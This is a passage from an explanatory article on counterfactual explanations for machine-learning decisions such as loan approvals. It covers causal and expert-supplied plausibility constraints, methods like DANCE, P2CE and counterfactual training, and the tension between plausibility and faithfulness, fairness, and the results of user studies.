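if education′ > education, then age′ > age.

Requiring age to increase whenever education does prevents a search from producing a counterfactual in which someone gains a doctorate without getting older. But the rule doesn't specify how much older the person must be, so it still allows a school-leaver to gain a doctorate in one year.

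A full structural causal model can supply the amounts. *Algorithmic Recourse*, the source of the example with a pass mark of $225,000, asks for the cheapest action instead of the closest person. It chooses the action a that minimises

cost(a), provided that the model approves x<sub>a</sub>,

where x<sub>a</sub> is the person after Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. In that example, the applicant needed a salary of $85,000, because the extra $10,000 also added $3,000 to their savings.

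This advice is reliable only if the equation behind it is accurate. If the applicant saves 10 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30, the pay rise adds only $1,000 to the balance. The score is then $85,000 + 5 × $26,000 = $215,000, and the bank refuses again.

### Dependencies that experts supply

Few lenders have a complete causal model, but their staff know many facts about how features go together. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* presents DANCE, a method that lets experts draw some or all of these dependencies as a graph and learns the rest from data. When an expert's rule conflicts with the data, the expert's rule wins. In its linear form, the method predicts each feature from those that point to it and penalises the difference:

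penalty = (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − vᵢ)², with vᵢ = Σ w<sub>p→i</sub> x′<sub>p</sub>.

Here n is the number of features, vᵢ is the predicted value of feature i, and w<sub>p→i</sub> is the weight of feature p in that prediction. A second form uses probabilities and can express a rule such as "if the person is a man, the probability of pregnancy is zero".

The linear penalty does not account for how a person already differs from the graph's prediction. Suppose the graph predicts a balance of 0.3 × salary, or $25,500 for a salary of $85,000. Pearl's method gives the applicant $28,000, because their balance is already $2,500 above the prediction for their actual salary and the method keeps that difference. DANCE treats the same difference as a sign of implausibility.

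The researchers compared DANCE with seven other methods on 140 datasets. DANCE achieved the best plausibility overall, but the researchers measured plausibility with the same formula that it minimises. Comparing DANCE with and without the penalty gives a better idea of the penalty's effect. With the penalty, plausibility was about 20 per cent higher, but the explanations changed more features and were less varied, and the model's confidence in the new decision was 10 per cent lower.

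They also used DANCE to improve marketing emails, with a graph drawn by marketing experts. For 65 per cent of 5,000 campaigns that a model had classified as poor, DANCE found a change that altered the model's prediction, most often a different sending time. For one cosmetics campaign, it suggested sending the email at 8 a.m. instead of 11 a.m., with no emojis or percentages in the subject line. The model was right only 67 per cent of the time, and the researchers did not report whether more people opened the revised emails.

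### Sets of trade-offs

People may disagree about whether one large change is easier than several small ones. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) therefore returns a set of options, compared by the average size of the changes, the largest single change and the number of features changed. It keeps an option unless another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Economists call the remaining options Pareto-optimal.

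Before comparing options, the method removes outliers with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the data. Separating an unusual person from everyone else takes fewer splits than separating a typical person.

The researchers give an example from the Adult dataset of American census records. A neural network predicted a low income for an unmarried person who worked 30 hours a week. P2CE offered three ways to change the prediction:

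- get married, work 36 hours and make a capital gain of $7,520
- get married and work 52 hours
- get married and obtain a degree

These three suggestions are more believable than two from DiCE, the method for generating diverse explanations, which involved working 97 hours a week. But all three require getting married. The other methods found three options that didn't, and the outlier check classed all of them as implausible. Offering several trade-offs gives people little choice if the plausibility rule has already removed the options they would want.

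### Training the model to have plausible explanations

All these methods take the model as given. Altmeyer and colleagues change the model instead. During training, their program repeatedly searches for counterfactuals and compares them with real people who had the desired outcome. The model then minimises

prediction error + λ × (score of the counterfactuals − score of the real people),

plus some further penalties. This lowers the scores of unrealistic counterfactuals and raises those of real people, until the search can succeed only by producing someone who resembles a real case. One of the further penalties makes the model harder to fool with tiny changes.

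In tests on nine datasets, the distance between a counterfactual and real people with the desired outcome fell by an average of 15.6 per cent. The gain was largest on an artificial dataset of concentric circles and more modest on the four tables of real data.

| Data | Distance to real cases | Successful searches, ordinary model | Successful searches, new training | Size of change needed with age frozen |
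|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | No clear change | 99% | 68% | No clear change |
| California housing | 11% lower | 100% | 100% | 44% lower |
| Credit card defaults | 10% lower | 100% | 72% | 18% higher |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% lower | 100% | 94% | 66% lower |

Fewer searches succeeded because the training removes easy but unrealistic solutions. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a longer search would find more solutions. Without a longer search, nearly a third of the people in the Adult data would get no explanation.

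The training is also meant to make a model rely less on features that people cannot change. With age protected, the credit card model stopped using age entirely, but on Give Me Some Credit the measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the increase, including that the data did not meet the assumptions of their proof, which covers only linear models.

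### Plausible changes are usually larger

If the model and the measure of distance stay the same, adding a plausibility rule cannot bring the closest counterfactual any closer, because the rule only narrows the set to choose from. How much further away it moves, if at all, depends on the data. De Oliveira and colleagues measured this by comparing P2CE with MAPOCAM, an earlier version of the search without the outlier check. For each dataset, they explained 50 decisions made by a logistic regression.

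| Data | Average change without the check | Average change with the check | Outliers without the check | Outliers with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0% | 0% |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.274 | 0.276 | 8% | 6% |
| Adult | 0.138 | 0.171 | 16% | 2% |

On the Adult data, the check reduced the number of outliers from eight to one but made the average change 24 per cent larger. The researchers counted outliers with a different detector, fitted to separate data, which gives better evidence than scoring a method by its own formula. On the German data, the check made no difference because the closest counterfactuals were already plausible.

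The benefit was greater for more complex models. When the researchers asked for several options for a neural network on the Adult data, 58 per cent of MAPOCAM's suggestions were outliers, compared with 11 per cent of P2CE's.

A larger measured change is not always harder to make. If a higher salary also increases someone's savings, a distance measure that counts both changes overstates the effort.

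### Plausible explanations can conceal what the model does

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least $60,000 and, through an accident of training, anyone with seven or more bank accounts. An applicant earns $45,000 and has two accounts. Hardly anyone with that income has seven accounts, so a plausibility rule discards the explanation that seven accounts would have led to approval, and the applicant hears only about income.

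The explanation is true, and the applicant may be glad not to open five pointless accounts. But the bank's developers and a regulator need to know about the accounts, because an explanation that leaves the accounts out makes a faulty model look sensible.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does, whether or not that looks sensible. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it probably belongs to the distribution of real people with the desired outcome, and faithful if it probably belongs to the distribution the model has learned for that outcome. In the learned distribution, combinations with higher scores count as more likely. The two distributions are the same only if the model has learned the data correctly.

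A method can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is very easy to fool. The risk is greatest when the method uses a generative model, because in lending, for example, the generative model determines which applicants look believable, and the bank's model only has to approve one of them. Two banks with very different models could therefore send an applicant the same explanation.

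ECCCo, a method that Altmeyer and others published in 2024, prioritizes faithfulness by looking for counterfactuals that fit what the model has learned. These are plausible only if the model has learned something plausible, so an absurd explanation is a sign of a problem with the model. In the experiments with counterfactual training, training on ECCCo's explanations generally gave the best results. Training on REVISE's explanations often led to smaller improvements and sometimes made the model's explanations less plausible.

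An applicant and a developer may reasonably want different explanations. Problems arise when a company gives everyone the plausible explanation and presents it as an account of how the model works.

### When "typical" reflects past disadvantage

A rule that keeps counterfactuals close to the data also limits them to what people like the applicant have usually done. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns $50,000, and a woman earns $45,000 as a care assistant. She could reach $50,000 by working longer hours or by retraining as an electrician. In the lender's data, 2 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men are electricians. If the lender discards any option that fewer than 5 per cent of the applicant's sex have taken, it will tell her only about longer hours, but it will tell a man with the same job and income about both options.

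Ignoring sex when measuring rarity would solve this problem. With equal numbers of women and men, 11 per cent of all borrowers are electricians, so both applicants would get both suggestions. But if employers in the woman's town refuse to hire female electricians, she may train for two years and be no better off. The lender's data show the effect of that obstacle but don't include what she would need to know to decide whether to try anyway.

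Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, propose requirements that would reveal the difference between the two care assistants. One, equal choice of recourse, is that different groups should have similar numbers of workable options. They also describe two people with similar finances, one told to earn $10,000 more and the other told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. They cite research in which minor changes to the data made recourse up to 20 times as costly for marginalised groups.

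Training a model to give plausible explanations can also shift the burden of change onto disadvantaged people. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a company could steer explanations towards features such as education, which these people may find harder to change.

### What freezing race and sex removes

It is sensible for recourse methods to hold race and sex fixed, as Guerrero and Rojas do with gender, because nobody should be advised to change either one to get a loan. The drawback is that the resulting explanations cannot show when a model uses race or sex directly.

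Suppose a lender's score is a person's income in thousands of dollars, plus 10 points for men, and the pass mark is 60. The lender refuses a woman who earns $50,000. If the search can change her sex, it finds that the lender would have approved her as a man. If the search must keep her sex fixed, the explanation is that she needs an income of $60,000, which is true but omits that a man with her present income would have been approved.

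Discrimination may sometimes still be noticeable when the search freezes race or sex. If the lender refuses every woman, the search finds no explanation for any of them, and somebody may ask why. In the example with 10 points, an auditor could compare women's and men's explanations and discover that women need $60,000 and men $50,000. But Slack and colleagues showed that a company can train a model to pass such comparisons, and Ezzeddine and colleagues cite a proof that counterfactuals can hide a model's unfairness. Testing directly whether a change of race or sex alters the decision is safer.

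Freezing a feature during the search changes only the explanation, while counterfactual training freezes it as the model learns, which can change the decisions themselves. Even then, a model that no longer responds to age may respond to a proxy, such as the length of a person's credit history. Freezing that as well would be unreasonable, since it grows every year.

### Do plausible explanations help people?

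Researchers have rarely tested these explanations with their intended users. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that only 21 per cent of the more than 100 methods covered by one survey had been tested with users.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* tested plausibility directly with an abstract game. Players fed a group of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the group grew or shrank depending on the mixture. Only one plant made the aliens multiply, and it worked only if the player also gave certain amounts of one of two other plants. After every two rounds, players saw what would have worked better. One group of players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw one taken from the training data.

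The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed 74, after excluding those who seemed inattentive or answered mechanically. Players who saw the closest examples had larger groups of aliens by the end than those who saw the plausible ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference was statistically significant only in the last two of the 12 rounds, where it was large (0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations). The two sets of players were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered.

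Plausibility may matter more in lending than in the game. The players didn't know what aliens normally eat, so they could not recognise a plausible meal, but a loan applicant would notice at once if an explanation suggested a 97-hour working week.

Upadhyay and colleagues studied recourse more directly by asking participants to act as career counsellors for students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses per student, each worth one star, so that the student could reapply successfully as soon as possible. Many courses ran only in certain semesters, but the algorithm that produced the explanations did not account for the timetable.

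The first experiment compared counterfactuals, which gave the number of stars that would have been enough, with reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills. The two later experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each analysis included 100 or 102 people, all of whom saw both kinds of explanation. In the table, the figure for reason codes comes second.

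| Compared with reason codes | Successful applications | Semesters needed when the timetable suited the advice | Semesters needed when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.00 and 2.08 | 2.90 and 2.47 |
| Bar chart | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.09 and 2.06 | 2.62 and 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.00 and 2.01 | 2.95 and 2.36 |

Showing people two counterfactuals significantly increased the success rate, but showing them one did not. When the timetable clashed with the advice, people with counterfactuals mostly followed the advice anyway and took about half a semester longer. Those with reason codes more often looked for a quicker route. About three quarters of participants still preferred the counterfactuals because they were specific.

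A plausibility rule would not have prevented the delay, because the dataset contained every possible combination of stars and every counterfactual was therefore already a realistic résumé. The counterfactuals did not account for a fact about the student's life. The size of the delay depends on the timetable, which the researchers designed so that following the advice would take three semesters when two were possible. The participants were also advising imaginary students. Even so, real applicants often have children, debts or leases that a lender's data do not show.

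### Which constraint suits which purpose

Someone seeking recourse needs advice they can follow, so it makes sense to hold race and sex fixed, work out the likely effects of each step, and let the applicant rule out options. An outlier check can then catch absurd suggestions, as long as it judges what is typical by the same standard for every race and sex. The experiments with students also suggest offering at least two options. Adding a ranked list of the most important factors might help people adapt the advice to their circumstances, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not test such a list together with counterfactual explanations.

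A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model relied on, including things nobody can change. If they suspect a mistake in their file, the best explanation may be a small change to a single entry. Limits on outliers can rule out that explanation, because a file with a mistake may already be an outlier. Suppose a clerk enters 2 years of experience instead of 32 for a 60-year-old nurse, and 5 years would have been enough for approval. An explanation that changed the 2 to 5 would show the nurse which entry to check, but a search with a plausibility rule may reject a 60-year-old nurse with so little experience and change something else. If the person suspects discrimination, the search must be able to change race and sex, and someone should check that each change in the explanation is necessary.

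An auditor should let every variable change and keep the implausible results, noting how common each combination is. The audit would then show the seven bank accounts as a fault in the model, though they should not be given to any applicant as advice. In the Adult example, where marriage appears in all three plausible options, an auditor could change only the marital status in many other files and see how often the prediction changed.
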